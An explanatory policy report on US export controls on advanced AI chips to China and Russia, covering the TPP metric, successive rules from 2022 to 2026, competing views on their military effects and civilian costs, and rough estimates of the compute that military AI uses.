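# Restricting AI chip sales to China and Russia: military effects and civilian costs

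## The chips, the rules and how computing power is measured

US export controls on AI chips require companies to obtain a government licence before sending the most powerful AI processors to China, Russia and many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and, since November 2026, Singapore and Brazil. The controls date from August 2022 and are written and enforced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. They also apply to foreign manufacturers and resellers, because almost every advanced chip relies on American design software or factory equipment. Successive administrations have justified the controls mainly on military grounds, arguing that AI chips help rival armed forces design weapons, process intelligence and mount cyberattacks. Opponents reply that armies need few of these chips and can get them anyway, so the controls mostly hurt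 civilian laboratories and companies.

### What an AI chip does

An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, very quickly, while an AI chip, or accelerator, does an enormous number at once. That suits AI because a model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

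Training builds the model. A program feeds in text, images or other data, measures the error in the output, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats the cycle many times. The largest models of 2023 took around 10^25 operations to train. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia and the standard unit in this field, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need some 320 years. Ten thousand of them would need under twelve days if they never had to wait for one another. In practice they do wait, because each chip handles a slice of the data or of the model, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. Real runs therefore take two or three times longer than this calculation implies, and the speed of the links between chips matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips.

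Inference, which means running the finished model, is easier to split across machines than training. Users' questions are independent, so separate machines can answer them without exchanging data. Each copy of the model mainly needs enough memory to hold its parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. The largest models need eight or more linked chips per copy, and a service with millions of users needs many thousands of machines, so inference can use as much computing power (compute) as training. But a single office using one open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can run it on one or two machines.

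An edge module is an even smaller, cheap computer, often the size of a hand, that runs an already trained model inside a robot, camera or drone without relying on a data centre. Nvidia's Jetson line is the main example. The Jetson AGX Orin performs up to 275 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and draws at most 60 watts, compared with up to 700 for an H100. It can spot a vehicle in a video feed but could not train a large language model in any useful time.

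### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

The US rules rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of "multiply-accumulate" steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can do each second, in trillions. Chip makers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the advertised speed. The H100's advertised speed at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations per second, so its rating is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it runs twice as fast, which gives the same rating. Including the bit length therefore prevents a maker from lowering the rating by quoting a different precision. Where precisions give different results, the highest counts.

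The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's rating. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density reaches 5.92, because buyers could otherwise combine many small, dense chips to get the same computing power. The Jetson AGX Orin has a TPP of at most 2,200, and the rules exempt chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

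Analysts convert a mixed stock of chips to H100-equivalents by dividing its total TPP by 15,800. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, has a TPP of 2,368, so 100,000 of them equal about 15,000 H100s. This conversion is based only on arithmetic speed. The H20's memory moves data faster than the H100's, and in inference a chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so an H20 is worth well over 0.15 H100s for that work.

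### From named buyers to whole countries

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted sales to particular buyers. The first Trump administration relied on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and bodies that may receive American goods only under licence, and on a similar list of military end users. These controls do not cover buyers that are not listed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, a business that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never listed Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

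The first country-wide control on AI chips, meaning one that covers every buyer in a country, came in a letter from the US government to Nvidia on 26 August 2022. The letter required a licence, effective at once, for any export to China or Russia of the A100 chip, the forthcoming H100, or any later chip that matched the A100 in both processing speed and chip-to-chip speed. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* quotes at length from the stock-market filing in which Nvidia disclosed this. The government's reason, in Nvidia's words, was the risk that the chips might go to "a 'military end use' or 'military end user'" in the two countries. Nvidia said about $400 million of expected sales to China were at risk, and it had no customers in Russia. AMD, its main American rival, reported the same restriction, according to Fortune (2022).

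The rule has a military purpose but also covers universities and hospitals. The official explanation is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which the Congressional Research Service describes as an effort to turn commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. If that policy works as Washington believes, a list of military buyers will always leave out civilian buyers whose work helps the military.

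On 7 October 2022 BIS turned the letter into a general regulation on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls it the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds, one for how fast it did arithmetic and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia kept selling in China by cutting the link speed of its chips there to 400 gigabytes a second, below the threshold of 600, and renaming them A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

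A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link test with the TPP and density thresholds described above. The A800, the H800 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090, now needed licences. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to Vietnam and much of the Middle East, and to chips that firms headquartered in China buy anywhere in the world. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of control begins. In 2024 BIS added a China-wide control on HBM, which Chinese firms need for their own chips.

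### A year of reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy freely. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them strong reason to grant it. Most other countries fell in between, with a limit on the total compute any one company could send to any one country. The rule also required a licence to export the parameters of the most advanced closed American models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, days before the framework was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

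The rules on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20 because of the chip's memory and link speed, which TPP doesn't count. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In August the government granted licences, and officials said they expected 15% or more of the revenue. No regulation ever set out that share, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the US Constitution forbids export taxes. Sales under those licences came to roughly $60 million.

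On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with the same TPP as the H100 and more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the strongest chip the agency names, falls just below both limits. To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The applicant must certify that American orders will not be delayed, that the buyer screens its own remote users, and that the sale does not breach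 the separate bans on military use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The compulsory test also makes the chips subject to a tariff. Nvidia's chips come mainly from factories in Asia, so they must pass through American customs to be tested, and a proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips when they are bound for customers abroad (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Taxing the chips as imports appears to avoid the constitutional problem with export taxes. Nvidia got its first licence, for small amounts, in February 2026, and by November it had stopped selling H200s under licence.

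### The remote access rule of November 2026

All of these rules dealt with where a chip goes. A Chinese company can also leave the chip in Malaysia and rent its computing power over the internet, which is called remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the regulations did not cover such a service because the provider ships nothing to the user. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

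The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others.

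Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 chips; The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate of 750. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about five months to perform the 10^25 operations used to train a top model from 2023, and in practice closer to a year. The limit therefore rules out renting enough computing power to train frontier models but still allows a good deal of smaller work.

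The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that operators have networked to act as one. Unconnected sites are counted separately. Read literally, the rule would let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, provided it was not the main user of any of them. The company could not train one large model across these sites, but it could serve a finished one to customers.

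If a data centre bought its chips without needing a licence and later begins to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold, its owner or operator must get one. Owners and operators that were already supplying such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to do so. Exporters must collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that if the data centre cannot or will not provide that evidence, the law will presume that the exporter knew.

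Commercial recommender systems are exempt because BIS holds that they do not pose the same threat. These systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, rank or suggest products and content based on users' behaviour. The exemption depends only on how the chips are used, and the same chips could later train a language model. Much therefore depends on the report that anyone relying on the exemption must file, and on whether anybody checks it.

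A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to barred buyers. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports each month on which chips were sent and where. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities, but the Emirates had already come under the licence rules in 2023. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a controlled data-centre chip, and it formally repeals the global framework of January 2025.

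Lawyers have focused on a passage in the preamble where BIS maintains that the 2023 wording always covered cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. BIS invites firms that thought otherwise to report their own violations. The National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban. The agency's position is awkward because it had earlier pressed Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, a House-passed bill that would give it authority over remote access. According to WilmerHale, BIS apparently thought then that it lacked the power it now says it always had. Anyone who challenges the rule in court will surely cite this.

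### Why Russia is a different case

Russia belongs to Country Group D:5, so every chip threshold applies to it. The easing of January 2026 does not, and licence applications for Russia still face a presumption of denial. In practice the thresholds hardly matter for Russia, because broader bans also cover chips that fall below them. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States required licences for nearly everything on its control list and adopted a general policy of refusing them. It then extended the ban to ordinary goods by customs code, and since 2023 that ban has covered the entire customs chapters for machinery, electrical equipment and instruments. The electrical chapter includes all integrated circuits, so a one-dollar washing machine microcontroller needs the same permission as an H100. The European Union, Britain, Japan and other allies have broadly similar bans.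 China can still buy most chips that fall below the thresholds.

| Goods or service, December 2026 | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips stronger than the H200 class | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| H200, MI325X and weaker controlled chips on sale in the United States | Licence, case by case, with conditions | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Rented compute above 12 million TPP in a third country | Licence, case by case; recommender systems exempt | The same |
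| Edge modules and other chips below the thresholds | Generally no licence for civilian buyers; licence for military ones | Licence for nearly everything, policy of denial |

### What Congress may add

BIS sets these numbers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. No statute fixes them, so an administration can loosen the controls as quickly as another tightened them. Three bills, including the two below, would reduce that freedom. The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling, and its sponsors want chips that can report which country they are in. Nvidia has built such software but opposes making it compulsory, according to Reuters. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

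The third bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, concerns the licences themselves. As introduced in the House, it would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress could then block a sale by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so in that form the bill would more often let Congress delay and publicise a sale than block it.

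On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put all three into the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. It had not yet voted on this bill, however. A year earlier the Senate passed a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, as part of its defence bill, but the measure was dropped from the final text after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

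## Three views of what the controls achieve

On 3 December 2026, Scott agreed to add the three bills to the defence act and chaired a hearing at which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott, a Republican, wanted chip sales to China blocked, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit. Huang answered in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the country does best when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. He and the senators all want an American lead but disagree about whether refusing to sell chips protects it.

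Supporters of denial want no advanced AI chips to reach anyone in China, because they believe nobody can separate the army from the rest of the country. Sceptics think the controls barely affect the army and mostly hurt companies and scientists. Supporters of managed sales would let China buy older chips under conditions while the best stay at home, which has been the Trump administration's reasoning since December 2025. Some people, including Huang, hold parts of more than one view. The dispute is almost entirely about China. None of these people proposes selling data-centre chips to Russia, so the only question there is whether denial makes any difference.

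### Denying the whole country

Gregory Allen, who worked on military AI at the Pentagon and later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the case in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. He begins with Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme, which started in 2017. Its staff found that the department's computers could not handle modern AI, and building new infrastructure took a significant share of a budget that eventually passed $250 million a year. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), began their own AI drive at about the same time and ran into the same shortage of computing power, when Chinese companies did not make AI chips. Allen quotes the phrase "No chip, no AI" from a 2018 report by Tsinghua University in Beijing to sum up the problem.

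He and others who favour denial supply the following argument between them:

1. Military strength will depend more and more on advanced AI, and advanced AI takes a great deal of compute.
2. The PLA draws its chips and its AI models from China's civilian economy.
3. Once a chip is in China, nobody outside can check who uses it or for what.
4. China cannot make enough good chips to replace those it cannot buy.
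5. Therefore only a limit on the whole country's compute will limit the PLA's AI, and an American lead in compute will become a military lead.

Allen's evidence that the PLA depends on civilian suppliers concerns chips. American companies obeyed the old ban on selling to military users, he writes, but Chinese resellers bought the same products and passed them on. When BIS (2022) issued the October rule, it said that some of its older controls applied only if an American knew that he or she was helping a forbidden programme, which military-civil fusion makes hard to know. Such controls get weaker as buyers get better at hiding what they are doing.

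*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the PLA could benefit from advanced chips without owning any. It reports that PLA units have asked suppliers for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other commercial firms. As far as the two researchers know, these firms, not the Chinese state, train the country's most capable models, many of them on American-designed chips. If the PLA adopts whatever the best Chinese laboratories produce, controls that slow those laboratories also slow the PLA's progress in AI.

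*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, is about how hard it is to check who uses exported chips and for what. An exporter can make the buyer promise not to let the military use the chips, but it cannot see whether somebody has since moved them or given a forbidden user a login. Even a buyer whose identity is certain can run anything on them.

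Supporters rely largely on Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) for the claim that China cannot fill the gap. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he argues that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves compute as the one American advantage. He expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to widen through 2027 because American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese factories on an older manufacturing process. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the restrictions to cover chips that are mainly good at inference as well. It called for an end to H20 sales shortly before the government stopped them in April 2025, and also wants BIS to track chips after export.

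The weakest step in the argument is from a national chip shortage to a military one, because a government can supply its army first. If the PLA needs one chip in a hundred, China could lose half its supply without the PLA losing any, and ordinary companies would bear the whole shortage. But Beijing cannot give the army a model that no Chinese laboratory had enough compute to train. The case for denial is therefore stronger where the military depends on the best available models than where it needs a fixed amount of computing for a particular job, such as simulating a missile.

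Supporters also concede some points. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, accepts that several military uses, especially recognising objects in images, do not necessarily need advanced chips, and he calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, thinks China's total number of chips matters less than whether a single Chinese laboratory can gather enough to match the American leaders. When the largest American clusters had about 100,000 chips, he judged that China could match them despite the controls. He expects the controls to hold China back later, when one model takes millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. If he is right, a strong Chinese model today is not evidence that the controls have failed, and supporters can put off the test of their view for years.

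### The stated aim and the objection to it

BIS justified its 2022 rule on military grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Officials also said they did not want to hold back China's economy, as Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, did in an April 2023 speech. The Biden administration's slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest.

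Other statements point to a wider aim. The 2022 rule also covered surveillance of Chinese citizens, which is mostly police work. Three weeks before BIS issued it, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. McGuire, writing for CFR, treats this as American policy towards China's AI since 2022, and in *China's AI Chip Deficit* he says the controls aim to maximise the American advantage in AI. Harithas sees the controls as one half of a strategy and a rapid expansion of American compute as the other, in a race to be first to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas. Both writers describe this wider aim as supporters of the controls.

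The aim has also shifted since then. When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased the rules on the H200 in January 2026, it said the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capability or supply. This standard concerns China's position relative to America's, so a purely civilian Chinese data centre would count towards it. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues in CSIS's *Export Controls* that the controls began with narrow security concerns and that the government has since used them to raise revenue, steer industry and bargain over trade.

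Critics object that a rule covering every buyer in China cannot restrict only the army, whatever officials intend. Allen answers that the controls apply only to the advanced versions of a few niche products, so it is wrong to call them economic "decoupling". He adds that China set out to replace foreign chips in 2015, long before the controls. The range of products is narrow, but the controls on them apply to every buyer in China, so a cancer laboratory needs the same licence as a missile institute.

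The seriousness of the harm to civilians depends on why the rule covers the whole country. If the reason is that resellers divert chips, the harm is a side effect. Officials could allow sales to a hospital if they were sure the chips would stay there, and better tracking might one day make them sure. If the reason is that the PLA adopts civilian models, the policy works by slowing China's AI companies, and no amount of tracking would make DeepSeek an acceptable customer. A government that relies on this second reason cannot also promise to leave China's AI industry alone, though it could still allow sales to the hospital.

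Some members of Congress no longer distinguish between military and civilian uses of AI. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January that the outcome of the AI race directly affects how the United States and China compare militarily, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan outrage after Trump greenlights Nvidia chips to China*. If so, any Chinese progress in AI is a military matter, and it is hard to name a civilian use that the rules should exempt. BIS did exempt one such use, recommender systems, from the remote access rule in November 2026.

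### Missing the army and burdening everyone else

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has stated the sceptical case bluntly. In July 2025 he told CNN that nobody needed to worry about China's military using American chips, because "they simply can't rely on it". He said Washington could cut off the supply at any time and China already had plenty of compute (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang downplays fears over Nvidia chips being used by China's military*). In 2026, after a trip to Beijing with President Trump, he said China had more than enough technology for its national security and Huawei was flourishing in Nvidia's absence (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*).

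Nvidia makes money from sales to China, so Huang is not a neutral judge, but the argument does not depend on him. Most weapons run on less advanced chips. The military work that does need data-centre chips needs few of them compared with what a whole country uses, and a large state can always get those by smuggling them, renting them abroad or taking first pick of its own factories' output. Any shortage the controls cause therefore falls mostly on universities, start-ups and smaller companies in China, which have neither priority access nor smuggled supplies. The controls also hurt the American firms that lose the sales.

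Two military commentators, Antony Wong Tong and Song Zhongping, told the South China Morning Post in October 2022 that armed forces want chips that are stable and resist interference, and that weapons take so long to develop that their designers use older generations of chips. The newspaper gave the example of the American F-35 fighter, whose main processor is about as fast as an Intel consumer chip from 2004. Intel made that chip with a 90-nanometre process (smaller numbers are more modern), while the new restrictions on Chinese chip factories began at 16 nanometres.

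The comparison is fair for the processors in aircraft and other weapons already in service, but it doesn't settle how the controls affect other military uses. BIS was mainly concerned with work that engineers and analysts do in data centres, such as modelling a warhead or sifting intercepted signals, which doesn't depend on the age of an aircraft's processor. The commentators were also speaking a month before the release of ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was thinking about using language models in a headquarters.

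Evidence that the PLA can get the chips it needs is awkward for both supporters and sceptics of the controls. McFaul and Bresnick found a PLA laboratory asking for sixteen H100s in 2025, and they cite it against Huang's claim that the Chinese military has no use for his products. A sceptic may reply that no customs service can stop sixteen chips. Allen, now at Decision Tree Research, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China, including military AI research organisations. He takes this as a reason for better enforcement, whereas sceptics see it as proof that the controls cannot work. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that smuggling on this scale is a sign that the controls are hurting China, because nobody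 goes to such trouble for something easy to buy.

The Chinese government rejects the military rationale for the controls. After the October 2022 rule, its foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve American technological dominance. That December, China brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization, where the United States replied that national security was not for a trade tribunal to judge. In November 2026, Chinese officials warned that further limits would disrupt global supply chains, and Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, complained that the remote access rule set everyone in China back (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Lau's remark supports the claim that the harm falls on civilians, and it also suggests that compute in China is scarcer than Huang has said.

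Some critics would keep the controls but revise them. The analyst Paul Triolo, in an essay for the Asia Society on the "small yard" slogan, accepts that the controls are an important tool. He objects that any definition of "advanced" soon goes out of date, and that the controls hurt American and allied firms as well as Chinese ones. He would adjust the thresholds to what the industry is making and coordinate them better with allies.

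The sceptical claims that China has all the chips it needs and that the controls damage Chinese science are hard to reconcile, because the controls can hardly do much damage unless compute is scarce. A consistent sceptic has to hold that compute is scarce for civilians but plentiful for the army. That is quite possible, because the army can get chips first, but it needs separate evidence about how Beijing distributes them.

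### Selling older chips under conditions

President Trump justified the H200 decision by saying it would benefit American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that supports the sales, gives a much fuller argument in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025).

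Supporters of H200 sales argue that a ban removes Huawei's main competitor. Every Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a possible customer for Huawei, which earns more and has more reason to improve its chips. If Nvidia may sell the H200, some of that money pays for Nvidia's next generation of chips instead. A ban may also drive software developers away from Nvidia permanently. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, while Huawei's chips use CANN. Switching takes time, so developers who have moved may never come back. Supporters also argue that the United States gives up little by selling the H200, because it belongs to a family of chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and is now two generations behind its best. The cap on shipments, the screening of users and the ban on military use are meant to address the remaining risk.

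David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has defended such sales as a way to take market share from Huawei. Huang makes a similar argument. Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* reports that he warned Congress in December 2026 that restrictions can give Huawei a protected home market in which to build scale and set its own standards. He also accepted that some sales are too risky and that national security must set the limits, a more cautious position than he took in 2025.

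Critics reply that China's drive for its own chips does not depend on what Washington does. The drive dates from at least 2014, and Feith points out that China came to dominate high-speed rail, solar panels and batteries even though the United States had no comparable controls on them. Bresnick thinks Beijing is both buying the best foreign chips it can get and paying for domestic ones, so American sales help with the first without slowing the second. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese laboratories, makes a similar argument in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He argues that China will need many years to build its industry and that American chips would sustain the country in the meantime.

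Both sides could be right about Beijing's intentions, since a ban can bring customers to a policy that already existed. It matters more whether Huawei has chips left to sell them. If Huawei already sells every chip that Chinese factories can make, each H200 sold in China adds to the country's compute without taking business from Huawei. That is roughly McGuire's position. If Huawei has unsold stock, or would build more factories once it was sure of buyers, Nvidia's sales do displace Huawei's. ITIF believes that China has a surplus of computing capacity and does not need the H200 to compete, but it also reports strong demand for the chip among Chinese companies, and the two claims are not easy to reconcile.

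Critics also object that nobody can enforce the conditions. McGuire notes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the most likely buyers are cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and that the Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. If an exporter certifies that such a buyer will keep the PLA out, the Commerce Department has almost no way to prove the certification false. McGuire concludes that applying the rule strictly would block nearly every sale, while applying it loosely would protect nothing. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), also calls the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable and calculates that the cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips.

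McGuire also worries about the cap because it is tied to American sales and rises whenever Americans buy more. If a later administration applied the same formula to Blackwell, Nvidia's next family of chips, he estimates that China could buy 2.5 million of the strongest Blackwells in a year. A policy meant to keep China a generation or two behind would then let it buy more compute with each generation. Supporters can answer that the formula applies only to the chips the January rule covers, and that BIS would have to write a new rule for anything stronger.

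China itself has turned out to be the larger obstacle to sales. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to stop ordering it. Beijing later let a handful of firms import some, according to Howell. Sacks soon said that China had rejected the chip and outfoxed the American strategy (Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but then stopped. Colette Kress, who was running the company during Huang's brief absence in November, did not explain why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

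People disagree about why Beijing has refused American chips. ITIF took Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as proof that the American ban was giving China what it wanted, a market reserved for its own firms. McGuire thought the H20 refusal was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. On the H200, Feith suspects that some officials want to force laboratories to use Huawei chips, while others are holding out for Blackwell or already have stronger chips through smuggling and rental. The H200 policy therefore offers little evidence so far of what steady sales to willing buyers would do, and its supporters need Beijing's consent to find out.

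### What each side expects, and the facts in dispute

The three groups make different forecasts about what would follow from each choice open to Washington.

| | If the United States sells China no advanced AI chips | If it sells H200-class chips under conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of denial | Chinese laboratories fall further behind as models need more compute, and the PLA's tools fall behind with them. Huawei cannot fill the gap. | China's compute jumps within a year or two. Its laboratories catch up, and the PLA gains through their models and through chips that the conditions fail to protect. |
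| Sceptics | Military programmes carry on much as before. Universities and smaller firms go short, and American companies lose revenue. | The army gains little, because it already had what it needed. Civilian users gain most. |
| Supporters of managed sales | Huawei takes the home market, improves its chips and then competes abroad. | Chinese developers stay on Nvidia's software, Huawei loses orders, and the United States keeps its lead because the best chips stay at home. |

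Some likely events would settle nothing. Everyone expects Huawei to make more chips next year than this year, so growth alone cannot show that the controls helped it. The useful comparison is with how fast it would have grown against Nvidia, and nobody can observe that directly. A good new Chinese model is equally hard to interpret, because its makers may have used smuggled chips, rented ones, older legal ones or better methods. The disagreement comes down to narrower questions that evidence can address:

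- How much compute do the important military uses of AI take? If a few hundred chips are enough, a limit on the whole country will hardly reach them, unless the PLA also needs the best models that China's largest clusters can train.
- How many American chips does the PLA obtain in spite of the controls, and how much does it rely on commercial Chinese models trained on such chips?
- How much less compute does China have than it would have had without the controls, once smuggling, foreign rental and Huawei's output are counted? Does Huawei already sell everything it can make?
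- When chips are scarce in China, who goes without, and how much research and business do they lose?
- Could anyone outside China tell whether a buyer there was keeping its promises about military use?
- In Russia, do the chips that matter in the war with Ukraine fall under the AI chip thresholds at all?

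## How much computing power military AI needs

Limiting China's total supply of AI chips constrains the PLA only if the PLA needs many chips, or needs models that take many chips to train. The best public evidence of what the PLA wants comes from its tenders, in which units describe a product and ask suppliers to bid.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, covers more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Units wanted software to pick submarines out of sonar recordings, match satellite radar images with video, translate Ukrainian documents, put false faces on real people in videos, and control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Most budgets were small, and many deadlines fell three to six months after signing, so the researchers think the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply. They found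 no tender for a major weapons system.

The study shows what the PLA is interested in but not how much computing the PLA does, because it does not count tenders by task and few of its examples give a number of chips. An estimate of scale therefore has to start from the models and programs. The table gives rough figures, in H100s unless otherwise noted, and the rest of the section explains where they come from.

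| Military work | To build the tool | To use it |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on a drone | One chip for a few days | One edge module per drone |
| Analysing intelligence with a language model | About 16 chips to retrain an open-weight model | One to three chips per copy of a mid-sized model |
| Simulating weapons and radar | No training needed for ordinary physics programs | From one server to tens of thousands of chips, depending on the detail |
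| Cyber operations | Little, if the unit adapts an existing model | One server to crack passwords; 20 to 200 chips per 1,000 AI agents |
| A leading general model | About 100,000 chips for six months (2025) | A dozen chips or more per copy |

### On board a drone

A drone that recognises targets runs an object detector, a model that marks the vehicles or people in each frame of video. The largest version of YOLOv8, a popular open-source detector, needs about 258 billion operations per frame, or 7.7 trillion a second at 30 frames a second. That is under 3% of the advertised speed of the Jetson AGX Orin, the hand-sized module described earlier.

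Training the detector also takes little computing power. The standard method passes about 118,000 labelled photographs through the model 500 times. Each pass takes roughly three times as many operations as running the model, because the program also has to work out how to correct the parameters. One H100 working at a fifth of its top speed would finish the total of about 5 × 10^19 operations in under three days. Collecting and labelling pictures of the enemy's vehicles is harder, and chip restrictions don't affect it.

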